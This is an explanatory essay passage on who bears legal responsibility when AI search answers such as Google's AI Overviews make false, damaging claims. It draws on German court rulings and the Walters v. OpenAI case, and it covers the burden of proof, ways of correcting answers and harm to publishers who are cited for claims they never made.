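In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled on a confabulation in a case that the radio host Mark Walters brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its accuracy and the journalist had not believed the claim. The Munich and Hamm courts were much less willing to rely on users' caution. The facts differ, since the journalist had access to the lawsuit and quickly established that the claim was false,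 while a person who reads an Overview about a bookshop may never look further.

### Who has to prove what

A dispute over a false answer can depend on whether the statement is true and where it came from. LG München I put the burden on Google to prove factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. Google offered the customer reviews as evidence, but the court replied that unknown users' complaints don't prove what they allege. Google also failed to show that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way.

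The Overviews also made a less damaging claim, linking the publishers to a debt collection agency. The court did not consider working with such an agency discreditable enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to prove the claim false. They lost on this point because their sworn statement denied links with the other companies but did not mention the agency. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false, which makes comparable cases harder to win.

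The German rule may lead operators to stop summarising criticism altogether, if they must prove that every damaging statement they summarise is true. A bookshop that really did ignore its customers could complain and have accurate warnings removed, because Google has no practical way to verify each review. The court considered the broader objection that liability would make AI in search impossible, and found that Google had offered no evidence for it.

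Proving the cause is harder for an outsider, because the operator holds the technical records. LG Berlin II notes that Google's systems write a new text for every search, so a claimant can't count on reproducing the answer later. Pfitzer advises victims to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time. Saving the cited pages also helps, since they may change. Even then, a claimant can show only whether the cited pages support the answer, not what produced it.

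If the victim had to prove the cause, an operator would benefit from keeping poor records. The Hamm clinic's defence, for example, relied on the fact that nobody could say why the chatbot had answered as it did. A fairer rule would presume that an answer is the operator's own statement unless the operator produces the page and the text that the model received. An operator that had accurately repeated a false page could then prove it easily. A match between the page and the answer would not be conclusive, but the operator could run a removal or editing test.

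A court could also order the operator to stop showing a false answer whatever its origin, and consider the cause only when deciding who pays damages. The victim would then not have to wait for a diagnosis to get the answer removed. If the repair firm lost €100,000 in contracts because an Overview accurately repeated a false page, the operator and the page's author could divide that sum. If the Overview had confused the firm with another company, the operator would pay it all. This keeps the fair part of the third position and leaves the argument about causes to the parties most likely to have the evidence. But many authors are anonymous or have no money, so a court would have to decide whether the operator or the victim bears the author's share.

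### Correcting the answer, the page or both

Knowing the cause of a false answer is most useful for deciding what someone has to correct. In the Munich case, only the answer needed correcting, because the warning on the law firm's page was about a different company. By the time of the judgment, searches for the bookshop and "scam" brought up a new Overview with advice not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. That is a better correction than deleting the answer, because it also helps people who have already heard the rumour.

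Google's legal duty did not end when the old claims stopped appearing. LG München I held that they might return, because the generated texts vary and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated them. An operator therefore has to block a claim however the system words it, which is much harder than deleting a page. In Aachen, the doctor found similar texts when he searched again with additional terms.

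Blocking can also remove true statements. The Hamm clinic stopped the false answers partly by filtering out the German word for a medical specialist. The filter would also suppress a correct answer about any colleague who did have specialist training, which a patient may reasonably want to know about.

When the system has accurately repeated a false page, both the page and the answer need correcting. If the operator changes only the answer, the page will continue to mislead readers and other answer systems. The old answer may also persist after the author corrects the page, until the system reads the new version, or longer if other sites have copied the error. A victim may therefore have to pursue the operator and several authors at once. The operator could help by telling the victim which pages the system used, including any the answer did not cite.

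A sensible first step after any complaint would be to compare the answer with its sources. If the sources don't support the claim, the operator can remove it without investigating whether it is true. If they do, the claim may still be false, and the operator has to ask the page's author for evidence or look for better sources. Similarly, German courts already expect companies that host other people's posts to pass a specific complaint on to the author and consider the reply. The operator could suspend the answer while it investigates, at least if the answer makes a serious accusation against a named person.

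### Publishers blamed for words they did not write

A false answer can also harm the publisher it cites. Readers of the Munich Overviews could have concluded that the law firm had accused the bookshop of fraud, although the firm's article did not mention the shop. The firm might have received an angry letter or lost a client because of a statement it never made. LG München I recognised part of this problem when it pointed out that the bookshop's owners could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, since they had not made the claims.

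The cited publisher may have its own legal claim. In 1980 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted, because a false quotation misrepresents the person who supposedly said it. The same reasoning could apply when an answer system writes "According to the law firm" before something the firm did not write. It applies less clearly when the system only places a link beside the statement, since readers may take the link as a suggestion for further reading.

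Naming the source in the sentence therefore helps only when the system has read it correctly. If an answer reads "According to the local history site, the bridge opened in 1913," but the site gives 1931, the answer is wrong about both the bridge and the site. Operators who want to reduce their liability by attributing more claims will need to check those attributions first.

### What would settle the open points

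The Federal Court of Justice could decide in the Hamm case whether unfair competition law makes a company responsible for its chatbot's statements, even if it can't explain them. Vetrugno expects the court to take up the question. But the clinic's website contained no false statement about its directors, so the ruling might not cover answers that accurately repeat a false page. To decide that, a court would need a case in which an Overview reworded one false page without adding anything and the victim had complained to Google. An American appeals court ruling on the same facts could settle much of the uncertainty about Section 230.

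The German courts also disagree about how users understand an Overview, which researchers could measure. The Berlin judges think ordinary users see it as a summary of other people's pages, while the Munich judges think users have no reason to doubt it. Both could be right, since a reader may know that an answer is a summary and still believe it. Researchers could show people the bookshop Overview, ask them who is accusing the shop and how likely the accusation is to be true, and record how many open a link. They should also test a version with a prominent warning, because the Munich court relied partly on the absence of one.
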